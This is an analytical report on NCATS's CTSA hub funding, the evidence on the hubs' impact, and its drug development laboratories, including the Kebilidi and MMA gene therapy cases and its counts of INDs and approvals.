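NCATS has promised that institutions receiving hub awards will get at least 95% of the core resources they had under their previous award. Existing hubs still have to apply and pass peer review, and because the current call has no "renewal" option, they apply as if they were new. A hub that fails review can lose all its hub funding.

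For hubs that do succeed, a stronger application brings little extra money. If "core resources" means the direct costs of the hub grant, a hub that had $5.0 million a year, and whose size still limits it to that amount, would get $4.75 million for a barely fundable application and $5.0 million for an outstanding one.

Other universities also have difficulty joining the network. If 60 hubs of equal size all kept their awards and each took the full 5% cut, the savings would pay for three more hubs. Otherwise, new hubs can join only if the budget grows or an existing hub fails review.

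Congress has made it harder for NCATS to change this. The 2014 spending law gave the CTSA programme its own line of $474.74 million. The UAMS Translational Research Institute, the hub in Arkansas, noted at the time that this took away flexibility in how the money could be used. In 2017 a Senate committee accused NCATS of ignoring what Congress wanted and trying to erode the hubs' funding. *Senate panel blocks NIH from revising translational research awards*, a news report reposted by NC TraCS, the hub at the University of North Carolina, says the committee told NCATS to make awards last five years and forbade it to reduce their number. The instruction came from one committee, not Congress as a whole, but NCATS said it would comply.

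There is a good case for keeping hub funding stable. A medical centre can't easily hire experienced trial coordinators and data specialists if their jobs may disappear every five years, and investigators need help that lasts as long as their trials. Hubs may also share their methods more freely when another hub's success doesn't threaten their budgets. These arguments apply mainly to services and are weaker for the research programme, where one hub may have a much better idea than another and NCATS could give more money to the best proposals.

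NCATS holds real competitions for some of the programme's money outside the hub awards. Its collaborative innovation awards, for example, go to teams from at least three institutions. A hub with a strong idea can win extra money from these smaller funds, but they are also easier to cut than the hubs when budgets fall.

NCATS may already find this promise hard to keep, because in fiscal 2027 it plans to pay continuing grants 10% less than it had committed. If the hub in the example won a new award of $5.0 million and took that cut the following year, it would receive $4.5 million, less than the promised minimum. NCATS would have to exempt the hubs from the cut or apply the promise only to the first year.

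### Money since 2025

Spending on the programme has grown fairly steadily for most of its life. NCATS's *CTSA funding information* (2019) shows six annual totals that rise from $477 million to $560 million. Congress provided $629.6 million for clinical and translational science activities in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, about two-thirds of NCATS's budget. It also gave N3C $4 million in 2026.

Although these totals stayed level, hubs lost money from awards they already held. Clinical Research Forum surveyed all 60 hubs in August 2025, and 41 answered. Of these, 26 said the NIH had cut their main award, as the administration removed activities related to diversity and health equity from existing grants. Most cuts were between 2% and 7%, and the largest was 13%. They ranged from $40,000 to $1.3 million a year. Some hubs thought the amounts were arbitrary, because hubs doing very similar work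 had lost very different sums.

The Forum represents the people who lost the money, and hubs with cuts to report may have been more likely to respond. Even if none of the 19 hubs that didn't respond had been cut, the cuts would still have affected 43% of the network. The survey's accounts of the damage are harder to generalize from. Hubs reported waiting between 36 days and four months for official notice of their awards, and at one institution the delay led to reduced hours or unpaid leave for staff.

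The NIH has also changed what it asks hubs to do. In 2021, one of the programme's goals was to address health disparities (differences in health between groups). The NIH now asks hubs to address the health needs of their populations, in a call it revised in March 2025 to match "agency priorities".

Larger changes to the NIH have so far failed in Congress. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by 41% and reducing its 27 institutes and centres to eight. Congress kept the institutes and roughly the same budget, according to Texas Public Radio's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped*. But through early July 2026 the NIH was committing its funds about 42 days later than its 2021 to 2024 average, and hubs can't pay staff with approved money until the NIH releases it.

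For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $583.5 million for the CTSA programme, a cut of 7.3%. NCATS says this would pay for 53 CTSA awards. If that figure covers all the hubs, the network would shrink for the first time in many years. ACTS's *News from the Hill* (2026) reported on 26 June that the House Appropriations Committee had rejected the cut and kept the programme at $629.56 million. ACTS, the field's professional association, was unsure whether the full House would pass the bill, which the committee had approved on a party-line vote. The Senate had not yet started on its own version. Even at the committee's figure, the programme would have the same budget for a third year running, and the hubs could buy less with it because of inflation.

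## What evaluations of the CTSA program have found

In 2011 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), which oversees the NIH, reported on how NIH staff had supervised the 38 hubs that won CTSA awards between 2006 and 2008. *NIH Administration of the Clinical and Translational Science Awards Program* found that staff had not documented any of the 38 hubs' progress in the way NIH policy required. They recorded a comparison of a hub's achievements with its objectives in only one case. Six hubs' files mentioned goals that the hub could not meet, but only one of those files had a staff note on what happened next. Most progress reports and half of the financial reports arrived late, and the files contained no evidence that the NIH had responded.

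The NIH agreed to improve its monitoring. The finding concerns record-keeping and doesn't show that the hubs did poor work, but it means there was no official account of how the programme's early results compared with its goals. The hubs still had no common measures of success when the Institute of Medicine reviewed the programme favourably in 2013. Evaluators have mostly had to rely on records kept for other purposes, such as publications, grants, patents and the public register of clinical trials.

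### Papers and citations

Hubs ask researchers to acknowledge the hub's grant in any paper it supported, so evaluators can find these papers in PubMed, the NIH's index of medical literature. *Charting the Publication and Citation Impact* (Llewellyn, Carter and colleagues, 2018) tracked publications and citations this way for the programme's first decade. *A snapshot of translational research funded by the National Institutes of Health* (Han, Williams and Zuckerman, 2018), a smaller study of six hubs, found that hubs published more as they matured and that other researchers cited their papers more than expected. Growth in publications is hard to interpret, because the count rises whenever a hub takes on more researchers and includes papers they would have written anyway.

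The largest recent study, *Academic influencers* (Nehl, Pelfrey and colleagues, 2025), covers 30,217 papers published between 2006 and January 2024 by people who held a hub's training awards. The papers' mean relative citation ratio was 2.02. This ratio compares a paper's citations with those of other NIH-funded papers in its field, and a score of 1 is average.

That mean is about twice the usual influence, but it doesn't show that a typical trainee's paper did better than average. The standard deviation was 7.43, so the papers must have differed enormously. If 98 of 100 papers were exactly average for their field and the other two attracted 52 times the usual number of citations, the mean would be 2.02 and the standard deviation about 7.1, close to the real figures. The actual distribution was surely less lopsided than this.

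Nehl and colleagues also looked for signs of use beyond the trainees' own fields. Policy documents cited 4,809 of the papers, or 16%. Clinical articles cited 13,012, or 43%, although the paper reports 56.9%. A citation in a clinical article is closer to the programme's purpose than an ordinary citation, but the study has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether 43% is high for researchers of this kind. Public attention is an even weaker sign, since 18 of the 63 papers that drew the most attention were about Covid.

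Other evaluators have found above-average citation rates at single hubs. *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects*, one of several evaluations that hubs have run on their own work, reports that papers from the Georgia hub's pilot projects received 1.66 times as many citations as papers from the same field and year.

Selection could produce all of these results even if the hubs had no effect. The NIH awarded hubs by competition, and strong universities won. The hubs then held competitions for training places and pilot grants, so the people in these studies had usually been selected at least twice before they published anything. Park and Vonortas, in *Translational research* (2022), collected data on 381 metropolitan areas. In areas that had a hub at some point between 2006 and 2015, universities spent an average of $496 million a year on medical and life science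 research, not counting the CTSA money, compared with $16 million elsewhere. Hub areas also produced 115 biomedical patents a year, compared with 5 in the others. The hubs could not plausibly explain differences that large, and selection may also explain a smaller difference in citations.

Han and colleagues measured how many of the programme's papers were translational. They counted a paper as "primary translational research" if PubMed listed it under one of 11 types, which cover clinical trials, observational studies and practice guidelines. Of 40,633 papers that acknowledged CTSA grants, 13.4% qualified. Among papers from ordinary NIH grants in behavioural and social science, 7.4% of those on applied research and 3.9% of those on basic research qualified.

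This is more useful than a count with nothing to compare it to, but the comparison is odd because behavioural scientists and doctors at a teaching hospital do different work, and the doctors would publish more clinical trials with or without a hub. Hubs also rarely pay for trials. If another part of the NIH funds a trial and a hub's statistician helps to design it, the paper can acknowledge both grants and count as the hub's. So the 13.4% suggests that hubs serve people who run clinical studies, as they are meant to, but it doesn't show that hubs cause more such studies. The definition also leaves out much of what the NIH now asks hubs to do. For example, a paper on a faster way to recruit patients for any trial is translational science, but PubMed might well not list it under any of the 11 types.

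### Researchers who use their hub

Comparing researchers at the same university removes some of these differences, because everyone there shares the same facilities and reputation. *If you build it, will they come?* (Combs, Carothers and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,746 members of the hub at Washington University in St. Louis over 11 years. Members could take part in five ways: using one of the hub's 17 research services, winning a pilot grant, mentoring, being a mentee, or helping to run the hub. For each of these, the evaluators matched members who took part in a given year with members who didn't but who had the same rank and broad discipline, and similar experience and output in the previous year. They then compared how the two groups did in the following year.

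Members who took part won 10% to 20% more outside grants, depending on how they took part, and published 3% to 10% more papers. An average member won about one grant every two years, so the gain is about one extra grant every 10 to 20 years. That could still be worthwhile across hundreds of researchers if the hub caused the gain.

The details give some reason to doubt that it did. The largest gain in grants went to mentors, who were there mainly to help others, while people who used the research services published only 3% more papers than those who didn't. Senior scientists who agree to mentor may already have careers that are going well, and matching on a single year's output can't rule that out. Researchers also tend to look for a statistician when they are already planning a grant application, so people who used the hub would be more likely to win grants even if its help made no difference.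 Combs and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true control group, and the hub's own grant paid for their work.

Even a real gain in grants could be worth little to the country. More than half of the grants and applications in St. Louis involved federal agencies, whose budgets don't grow when applicants get better statistical help. If the hub's help gets one proposal funded, another loses out. The public gains if the newly funded project is better than the one it displaced, but a count of grants can't show whether it is.

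*A Quasiexperimental Evaluation of a Clinical Research Training Program* (2023) was a tougher test. It followed 43 junior faculty at the University of Michigan who held KL2 awards, the forerunners of today's K12 awards, and compared them with about 200 colleagues who had won similar career awards from the NIH. Both groups had therefore won competitive awards, and the evaluators also matched them on age, year of award and earlier federal grants. The outcome was winning an R01, the NIH's main grant for independent researchers.

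Seven of the 43 KL2 scholars won an R01. They were about as likely to win one as their matched colleagues, but the ones who succeeded did so sooner. It is hard to conclude much from the speed of seven people, and there is also a simple explanation for it. The hub's KL2 award lasted two years, while the other awards lasted four or five, so KL2 scholars had to look for new funding earlier. One passage in the methods also suggests that the study measured time to an R01 from a researcher's first NIH career award of the other type. If so, it left out the KL2 years of scholars who went on to one of those awards.

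The null result is also informative, within limits. With 43 scholars, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in the chance of winning an R01. It also compares one form of support with another, so it doesn't show how the scholars would have done with no award.

### Enrolment in clinical trials

Trial enrolment is a more direct measure of what hubs are for than papers and grants, which are further removed from patients. *Assessing the impact of the NIH CTSA program* (Liu, 2013) matched hub institutions with similar institutions outside the programme and compared how many patients enrolled in the trials they sponsored. Enrolment at the hub institutions began a new upward trend 338 days after the award, while the matched institutions showed no such change over the same period.

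Looking for a change in trend accounts for hub universities being bigger from the start, but not for the possibility that they were already preparing to grow. A university may be hiring clinical researchers and building facilities with its own money while it prepares a winning application. Enrolment would then rise after the award but not because of it, and a matched university without such plans would see no similar rise.

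The timing doesn't settle the question. Eleven months is short for a new hub to hire staff, help design a trial, get it through ethics review and start enrolling patients, which makes it more likely that some of the growth would have happened anyway. But a hub could quickly supply nurses or recruiters to existing trials that were short of patients. An evaluator could separate these explanations by checking whether enrolment rose mainly in older trials or new ones, and whether the trials that grew had used the hub.

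Some of the extra patients might otherwise have joined a trial at another hospital. Recruiting them would improve the hub institution's figures without increasing the total number of patients in trials.

### A comparison of 381 metropolitan areas

Park and Vonortas avoided part of this problem by counting activity across whole metropolitan areas from 2006 to 2015. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change over time in 46 areas that received CTSA money at some point with the change in 335 that never did. The outcomes were biomedical patents, clinical trials and new grants under the NIH's Small Business Innovation Research scheme, which pays small companies to develop early-stage products.

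The raw trends for small-business grants show how the method works. After the award, the number of grants fell by about 6% in hub areas and about 30% in other areas. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the hubs account for the gap of 24 percentage points. But in the five years before the award, grants had already fallen faster in the areas without hubs, by 15% compared with 7% in hub areas. Park and Vonortas considered these earlier trends similar enough to proceed, though some of the later gap might have opened up anyway.

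Their main estimates don't rest on the raw trends alone. They come from a statistical model that takes account of permanent differences between areas, national changes from year to year, and local conditions such as income, population density and research spending. The model also uses the amount of CTSA money each area received, on a logarithmic scale. For small-business grants the coefficient on log funding is 0.00725, so that, with everything else held constant, the expected number of grants is proportional to

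funding<sup>0.00725</sup>

Doubling the funding increases the number of grants by half a percent (2<sup>0.00725</sup> ≈ 1.005). Hub areas averaged 5.95 grants a year, so doubling a hub's budget would bring one extra grant about every 33 years. For patents the coefficient is 0.00518, so doubling the funding adds a little under 0.4%, or 0.4 patents a year on an average of 115. (The paper's somewhat larger figures, 0.043 grants and 0.6 patents, correspond to multiplying the budget by 2.7.) Park and Vonortas conclude that the programme's effects are positive but relatively small.

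The same coefficient implies a much larger effect for creating a hub where there was none than for doubling an existing hub's budget. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the model must use a substitute value for areas and years with no funding. The lowest value of log funding in the paper's summary statistics is 0, the logarithm of 1, so the model appears to treat an area with no CTSA money as if it had received one dollar.

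On that assumption, going from nothing to $12.5 million, the average in hub areas, multiplies small-business grants by 12,500,000<sup>0.00725</sup>, or about 1.13. This calculation is not in Park and Vonortas's paper, and it is correct only if their coding has been understood correctly. The table applies it to all three outcomes, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

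| Outcome | Coefficient | Effect of doubling funding | Effect of going from nothing to $12.5 million | 95% interval for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business grants | 0.00725 | +0.5% | +13% | 0% to +27% |
| Biomedical patents | 0.00518 | +0.4% | +9% | 0% to +19% |
| Clinical trials | 0.00140 | +0.1% | +2% | −4% to +9% |

The two readings differ because the model gives every doubling the same effect, whether the budget rises from $1 to $2 or from $6 million to $12 million. Getting from $1 to $12.5 million takes almost 24 doublings, most of them at budgets too small to run an office. The larger figure probably reflects the data better, because funding in these areas mostly jumped from nothing to several million dollars. If the model had measured funding in thousands of dollars, with zero treated as one thousand, the same jump would have counted as fewer than 14 doublings.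 The estimated effect of each doubling would then have been larger, but the estimate for the whole jump would probably have been about the same.

A check in the paper supports this. When Park and Vonortas replaced the amount of money with the number of hubs in an area, each additional hub was associated with 6.3% more small-business grants, which is about half of 13% but far more than 0.5%.

In an average hub area, the 13% increase is about two-thirds of a grant a year, and the 9% increase is about nine patents. Across 46 areas, that would make roughly 30 extra grants and 430 extra patents a year, for more than $500 million of CTSA money. This would be a poor return if the programme existed to produce patents and small companies, but it has other aims, and neither count would include many of a hub's useful results.

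### How far to trust the estimates

The confidence intervals for grants and patents both reach down to about zero. Park and Vonortas counted a result as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.1, while most researchers use 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) The p-value was 0.053 for patents and 0.047 for small-business grants, but the grant figure rose to 0.086 under another standard model for counts. The model also had to drop every area that never won a small-business grant, so the grant result is based on 178 of the 381 areas.

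Translation is slow, so a hub's effect would probably build up over several years. The estimate for small-business grants was larger when the model used funding from five years earlier, and it was still fairly large at six years. At the other delays tested, it was small and indistinguishable from zero. The effect may take five years to appear, but testing several delays also creates a good chance that one will look impressive by chance.

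A more serious weakness is that the patent result may not be specific to medicine. Park and Vonortas tested this by running the same analysis on patents for electrical devices and for information security, which a medical hub should hardly affect. Neither result was statistically significant, and they concluded that the effect seemed to be confined to biomedicine. But the coefficients were 0.00643 for electrical devices and 0.00541 for information security, both slightly larger than the 0.00518 for biomedical patents, and they missed significance only because the estimates were less precise. If areas with hubs were gaining patents of every kind at about the same rate, the cause is more likely to be something else about those areas, such as a growing technology industry.

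It is also unclear how hubs would lead to more small-business grants. Park and Vonortas tested whether hubs help researchers patent discoveries, around which companies then form. The link through patents was only about a tenth the size of the link that remained unexplained, and it could have been due to chance. They found no link through clinical trials. They suggest that publications might provide the connection, but they had no data on publications by area.

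The study found no effect on the number of clinical trials themselves. At face value, the interval in the table rules out an increase of more than about 9%, which would contradict the upturn that Liu found. However, before the awards, trials had risen by 24% in the areas that later got hubs and by 88% in the others. If trials would have kept growing faster in the other areas, a hub could have increased trials in its own area by only enough to stop it from falling further behind, and the method would show no effect. Park and Vonortas say that this limits what they can claim about cause.

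Part of that 88% growth may have come from researchers registering more of their trials rather than running more. Medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and Congress widened the legal requirement in 2007. Areas with little experience of registering trials may have had more catching up to do than the big research centres.

The two studies also measured different things. Liu counted patients in trials that the institutions sponsored. Park and Vonortas counted every trial with a site in the area, including international drug company trials that used a local hospital. The average hub area had more than 650 trials a year by this measure. A hub could substantially increase enrolment in its own university's trials and barely change that total. So the evidence is compatible with a local benefit of uncertain size, but gives little reason to believe in a large effect on the wider region.

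### NCATS's own figures

When NCATS asks Congress for money, it relies on another kind of evidence, such as the time it says SMART IRB, the shared ethics review system, has saved. *A collaborative, academic approach to optimizing the national clinical research infrastructure*, an account of the Trial Innovation Network's first year, also credits the early hubs with starting trials faster through shared reviews and common contracts.

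These claims are plausible, and they are easier to test than claims about citations because they are more specific. An evaluator could compare similar trials with and without a shared review, measuring the time from the first application until the last hospital is ready to enrol patients. Measuring only the ethics board's review time would make the system look faster than it is, because a hospital can accept another board's decision within days and then spend months on its contract. Hospitals that join such a system early are probably better organized, so the evaluator would also have to account for that difference.

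NCATS also says it contributed to 12 INDs (applications to test new drugs in people) between 2021 and 2024. An IND is a real milestone, and 12 are few enough to examine individually. But "contributed" can cover anything from paying for the toxicity tests to giving advice on a form. And like any count of successes, the figure doesn't show how many would have happened without NCATS.

### Asking researchers about their impact

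Several hubs have tried to measure effects on health more closely by asking researchers directly. Many of them use the Translational Science Benefits Model, published in 2018 by Douglas Luke, who also co-wrote the Combs and colleagues study, and others. It divides the benefits of research into clinical (such as a new surgical procedure), community, economic and policy benefits (such as a change in the law).

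*Leveraging the translational science benefits model to enhance planning and evaluation* (2025) describes how one hub turned the model into a survey. The hub surveyed researchers who were just starting projects with its support and others who had recently finished. At this stage, it wanted to know whether researchers could describe the potential impact of their work in the model's terms and whether they would accept being asked to do so.

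Such a survey can pick up things that no database records, such as a clinic that changed its routine after a study. It may also lead researchers to think earlier about who will use their results. But it is a limited measure of what hubs achieve. Researchers have an incentive to describe their work generously, and people who have just finished a project can't know what will come of it in ten years. Most importantly, a researcher can report that a project changed medical practice but can't easily judge whether it would have done so without the hub.

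The hub could make the answers more useful by checking a sample of them. If a researcher reports that a hospital adopted a new procedure, someone can ask the hospital when and why it did so. These independent checks cost more than a survey, but they would come closer to measuring the changes in medical practice that NCATS's advisers asked it in May 2026 to track.

### The comparison nobody has run

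The obvious study would compare universities that narrowly won a hub with universities that narrowly lost. Reviewers score the applications, so the NIH should know which ones fell just on either side of the funding cutoff. Both groups would have had the ambition to apply and a competitive plan, which matched institutions may lack. None of the evaluations above makes this comparison, and nobody appears to have published one that does.

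Comparing universities that won with those that lost would have been easiest in the early rounds, when the programme was growing from 12 hubs to about 60. Many of the early losers probably won a year or two later, so an evaluator would have to focus on the years in between or keep each university in the group set by its first result. The outcomes could include enrolment, how long trials took to start, and how many finished and reported their results.

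The main obstacle is the small number of universities. Suppose 15 narrowly won and 15 narrowly lost, and five-year enrolment growth among similar universities has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The difference between the two groups would then have a standard error of about 11 points, and the study could reliably detect a hub's effect only if it were about 30 points or more. It couldn't reliably distinguish a useful improvement of 10 points from no effect.

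Individual services would be easier to test. A hub that gets more requests for recruitment help or statistical advice than it can meet could choose among the suitable projects by lottery, then compare those that won with those that lost. Hubs already employ people who know how to run a randomized trial. The St. Louis hub alone had about 1,300 members in 2018, and roughly a third of members used its research services in a given year, so a few hubs working together could enter hundreds of projects. The lottery would remove the difference in ambition and planning that has complicated every study of hub users so far. NCATS would learn which services help trials to finish, though not the value of the whole network.

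## NCATS as a developer of stalled drug candidates

NCATS also develops drugs in its own laboratories, mostly for diseases that attract few companies. The laboratories have about 125 staff and received $100 million in fiscal 2026, a little over a tenth of the centre's budget. Matthew Hall, who runs them, told NCATS's advisory council in May 2026 that they had contributed to 58 INDs and four drug approvals. These results are much closer to treating patients than the papers and grants that evaluators of the CTSA programme have had to count, but it is just as hard to tell how many would have happened without NCATS.

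### Why companies drop drugs that might work

Most abandoned drug candidates turn out to be toxic or ineffective. But companies also drop candidates that might have worked, sometimes because too few people have the disease. Philip Brooks, the acting head of NCATS's rare diseases division, told the same council meeting that more than 10,000 rare diseases have a known molecular basis and only about 600 have an approved treatment.

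Suppose 20 American children a year are born with one of these diseases, and a company could sell a one-time treatment for $1 million. Even if it treated every child, it would take in only $20 million a year. If the trials and manufacturing process cost $200 million, the company would need ten years of sales to recover that, before paying for anything else.

A drug can also stall because of changes at the company that owns it, regardless of whether the drug works. When two companies merge and both have a candidate for the same disease, the new company may keep only one. A company may leave a whole field of medicine, or run short of cash and spend what it has left on its most profitable prospect.

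Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a drug candidate for business reasons or because it failed. Companies often keep what they know about a dropped candidate to themselves, and a company with disappointing results may say instead that its priorities have changed. A public developer therefore needs to see the company's data before it takes over a project, and it should still expect to pick some bad candidates.

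### From a compound to an IND

A project can start with little more than an idea about what goes wrong in a disease. NCATS then uses automated equipment to screen large numbers of compounds for a drug. Its collection includes nearly every drug approved for use in people, according to NCATS's *Our Impact on Drug Discovery and Development*. If one of those works, researchers already know a good deal about its safety.

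A new compound usually needs more work. Chemists alter its structure so that it acts more strongly on its target or stays in the body long enough to be useful. Animal studies show how the body absorbs the compound and gets rid of it, what doses cause harm, and which organs they damage.

A university laboratory may be able to make enough of a compound for its mice, but the FDA wants evidence that each batch for people will be pure, stable and of the right strength. NCATS scientists worked on formulating a pancreatic cancer treatment from Optimum Therapeutics, a San Diego company, as well as on making clinical-grade material and on the toxicity studies for the IND.

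NCATS buys much of this work from contractors. Andre Pilon, one of its scientists, told the council that virtually all of the laboratories' programmes use outside suppliers. The contracts let the government keep the rights to inventions when that serves the public interest, so a supplier's claims are less likely to hinder a partner. NCATS therefore contributes partly as an experienced customer that knows which tests the FDA will want and who can run them.

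The laboratories normally take a candidate as far as the IND. According to an NIH project record on Grantome, a database of research grants, they can support some candidates through phase 2B, which is also the legal limit for most diseases. After that, NCATS needs someone else to continue development. Another Grantome record describes a gene therapy for Pompe disease that Asklepios BioPharmaceutical licensed while NCATS was still working on it. Asklepios formed a new company to continue clinical development.

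NCATS sometimes works with other parts of the NIH. It developed an opioid addiction drug with the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and did the toxicity, safety and manufacturing studies. The FDA cleared the IND in 2025, and a phase 1 trial was under way by May 2026. NCATS also takes formal responsibility for some trials. Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA clears IND for investigational SUMF1 gene therapy in multiple sulfatase deficiency* (2026) reports on one such case, a treatment for a very rare disease whose patients live to about 13 on average.

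### Kebilidi and the question of credit

NCATS's laboratories contributed to Kebilidi, a gene therapy for AADC deficiency. Children with this inherited disease lack a working enzyme needed to make dopamine and serotonin, and in severe cases they never learn to sit or walk. A surgeon infuses a modified virus carrying a working copy of the enzyme's gene into a part of the brain that controls movement. The FDA approved Kebilidi in 2024 as the first gene therapy for the disease.

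Paul Hwu, a paediatrician at National Taiwan University, developed the therapy, and the university licensed it to Agilis Biotherapeutics, a small American company. Before the phase 2B trial began, Hwu's group had treated 18 patients, who had made substantial gains in movement and cognition, according to Drug Development & Delivery's *Agilis Biotherapeutics Announces First Patient Treated in Phase IIb Clinical Study*. The University of Florida did the initial manufacturing and toxicity work.

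Agilis Biotherapeutics then won a place in NCATS's programme for rare and neglected diseases. NCATS scientists produced data on the therapy's safety, its manufacturing and where the virus travels in the body. *Kebilidi (eladocagene exuparvovec-tneq) for AADC deficiency* (Wexler, 2024) notes that PTC Therapeutics acquired the therapy from Agilis in 2018. PTC later submitted it to the FDA.

The main trial enrolled 13 children, none of whom had any gross motor function at the start. Of the 12 assessed after 48 weeks, eight had improved, according to ASGCT's *Cell & Gene Therapy Approval*. The trial had no control group, but AADC News' *The long road between a promising idea and a child who needs it* reports that the main analysis compared the 12 with 44 untreated patients. If untreated children rarely gain motor function, improvement in eight of 12 is persuasive even without randomization.

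NCATS counts Kebilidi among the approvals that its laboratories "enabled", but European regulators had approved the same therapy in 2022, two years before the FDA. By then, the therapy belonged to a company able to complete its development, and the promising results in patients had come from Taiwan. The European approval makes it harder to believe that the therapy would have been abandoned without NCATS. It doesn't prove that NCATS was unnecessary, because the company may have used NCATS's data in Europe too.

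Agilis could probably have bought the same studies from contractors if its investors had been willing to pay, so NCATS may have saved the company time and money rather than saved the drug. One way to find out is to track the candidates NCATS rejected. Agilis described the selection as competitive, with several expert reviews, so there should be a list of them. If most reached an IND anyway, NCATS added less than its count suggests.

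### A gene therapy that its owner gave away

NCATS has a stronger claim to developing a stalled candidate in methylmalonic acidemia (MMA), an inherited disease in which the body can't break down certain proteins and fats. Acids build up in the blood and organs, and some patients need liver and kidney transplants. NIH researcher Charles Venditti and the company Selecta Biosciences developed a gene therapy for MMA and obtained an IND. In 2023, weeks before the first patient was due to receive it, Selecta stopped the project for financial reasons.

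Selecta donated two finished batches of the product to the NIH, along with laboratory materials and regulatory documents. According to NCATS's *New Path for a Gene Therapy Trial at NIH*, the centre committed about $2.2 million over five years to restart the project. That is very little for a drug trial, and it was enough largely because Selecta had already paid to make the product.

To restart the project, NCATS first assessed its feasibility and risk. Its staff then resumed stability tests of the stored therapy, set up the laboratory assays again, and revised the trial design. The FDA received the new IND on 8 April 2026 and cleared it a month later, as NCATS's *FDA Clears IND for Gene Therapy Candidate to Treat Rare Metabolic Disorder* (2026) reports.

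It is clearer here than for Kebilidi that the work would not have happened without NCATS. Selecta had withdrawn its IND and given the product away, so it plainly wasn't going to run the trial. But the medical benefit is still unknown. NCATS had expected the trial to begin in autumn 2025, but by the time the FDA cleared the IND the following May, the project had obtained two INDs and nobody had yet received the therapy.

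If the trial succeeds, someone will have to manufacture more of the therapy and sell it in the market that Selecta left. Good results would remove much of the scientific risk and might attract a company, but they wouldn't increase the number of patients.

### New uses for old drugs

In its 2027 budget request, NCATS also claims part of the credit for the FDA's approval of omalizumab, a drug already sold for asthma, to treat food allergies. NCATS says companies had discontinued research on a food allergy treatment, and the CTSA programme continued it with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology has since issued guidance on using the drug. NCATS's account doesn't mention any work by its own laboratories, so this approval is separate from the four that Hall reported.

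Omalizumab is a counterexample to Vagelos's 2012 argument that the owner of a drug already on sale should pay for trials of new uses. If NCATS's account is right, leaving these trials to companies would have delayed or prevented the evidence. But the public still paid part of the cost of expanding a private company's market, which is what Vagelos objected to.

Cyclodextrin, a candidate treatment for Niemann-Pick disease type C, is a less successful example. In this inherited disease, cholesterol and other fats build up in cells and damage the brain. NCATS's work on the drug led to a trial at the NIH, and by January 2019 NCATS was listing that trial among its achievements. But in 2018 Mallinckrodt, the company then developing the drug, had announced that a controlled trial found no significant difference between treated and untreated patients.

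Hall told the council in 2026 that cyclodextrin had improved patients' outcomes and that an application was pending at the FDA. The minutes list it as an IND, but a drug that has already been through trials would normally need an application for approval. Hall's claim about outcomes may rest on later data, but the minutes include no figures. Until the FDA decides, the cyclodextrin project is stronger evidence that NCATS can get a drug into trials than that the drug works.

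NCATS also set up a programme, listed in its *Program Index* as Discovering New Therapeutic Uses for Existing Molecules, for compounds that companies had shelved before approval. These compounds need less early work because their owners have usually paid for toxicity tests and perhaps early trials, but far fewer people have taken them than have taken an approved drug. NCATS does not credit the programme with any of the achievements in its 2027 budget request. This is weak evidence that the programme has had no successes, because the request lists only selected achievements, but an agency asking for money would normally mention a success.

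### What 58 INDs amount to

NCATS's published counts don't quite agree with each other.

| Source | INDs | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| News story, November 2024 | 55 | Three drugs and one gene therapy |
| Biennial report, to the end of 2024 | 54 | Four |
| Budget request for fiscal 2027, covering 2025 | 56 | Kebilidi called the third |
| Advisory council, May 2026 | 58 | Four |

The differences are small. NCATS's *2023–2024 Biennial Report* (2025) and the council minutes both give four approvals, and the budget request may have left one out. A bigger problem is that the counts don't show how much NCATS contributed to each approval, which is also true of the CTSA programme's 12 INDs. NCATS also credits its rare disease clinical research network with 12 approved treatments since 2010 because their trials used the network.

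At the May 2026 meeting, council member Jonathan Himmelfarb asked what proportion of INDs end in approval. Hall said that many candidates were still in trials, that approval also depends on commercial considerations, and that he expected the number to grow. The minutes record no percentage in his answer, but by his totals the proportion so far is 4 out of 58, or 7%.

For comparison, Evidence-Based Oncology, a medical journal, cites a 2018 MIT estimate that 13.8% of drugs entering clinical trials are eventually approved. At that rate, 58 candidates would produce eight approvals, but many of NCATS's candidates haven't had time to finish. If the FDA cleared the 58 INDs at an even pace over 14 years, and approval takes eight years after an IND, only about 25 candidates have had long enough, and four approvals out of 25 is 16%. If approval takes five years, about 37 have had long enough, and the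 rate is 11%. NCATS's success rate could therefore be above or below the industry average, and the totals don't include the dates needed to tell which.

Some candidates are close to a regulatory decision. Hall told the council that RUC-4, a treatment for heart attacks, had positive results in a phase 3 trial, and that European regulators were considering a drug for sleeping sickness. If regulators approved these two drugs and cyclodextrin, the total would rise to seven, or 12% of the 58.

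The mix of candidates also makes the comparison difficult. NCATS takes on projects that companies don't want, which should lower its success rate if companies are good at judging which candidates will succeed. But many of its projects concern diseases with a single known genetic cause, and some involve drugs that doctors have used for years, which should make success more likely. The MIT estimate also starts from entry into trials, and an IND doesn't always lead to a trial, as the MMA therapy shows.

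Even a success rate well above average wouldn't show that the drugs would have been developed later, or not at all, without NCATS. This is more doubtful for RUC-4 than for the MMA therapy, because heart attacks are common and a good treatment could sell widely. For each approved drug, an evaluator would need to know whether a company had offered to do the same work, and how much later it would have finished.

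Hall presented one estimate of time saved, an average of 3.6 years, from an independent analysis of the branch that prepares candidates for trials. The analysis also credited the branch with an economic impact of $2.45 billion from 2012 to 2024, more than 12,600 jobs, and a return of 10.9 times its cost. If the return is the impact divided by the cost, the branch cost about $225 million over 13 years.

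The time saving is the most interesting of these figures, because a drug that arrives 3.6 years earlier helps patients even if a company would eventually have developed it. But the minutes don't record how the analysts measured the saving. A comparison with similar projects that NCATS didn't help would be much more convincing than its partners' recollections. The jobs figure is little use for judging a drug programme, since any research spending employs people.

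### Tools for more than one drug

The Cures Acceleration Network pays for some of NCATS's work on methods that any company could use. It also pays for individual treatments, including the MMA therapy. The network's budget has grown from $10 million in NCATS's first year to $75 million in fiscal 2026, although the administration has asked Congress to cut it to $69.5 million in 2027.

Collins hoped that tissue chips, which contain living human tissue, would reveal toxic effects earlier. NCATS has since set up four centres to make chips for organs such as the liver and kidney and to seek FDA recognition of them as drug development tools. Once the FDA recognizes a chip for a particular purpose, any company can use it for that purpose in its applications.

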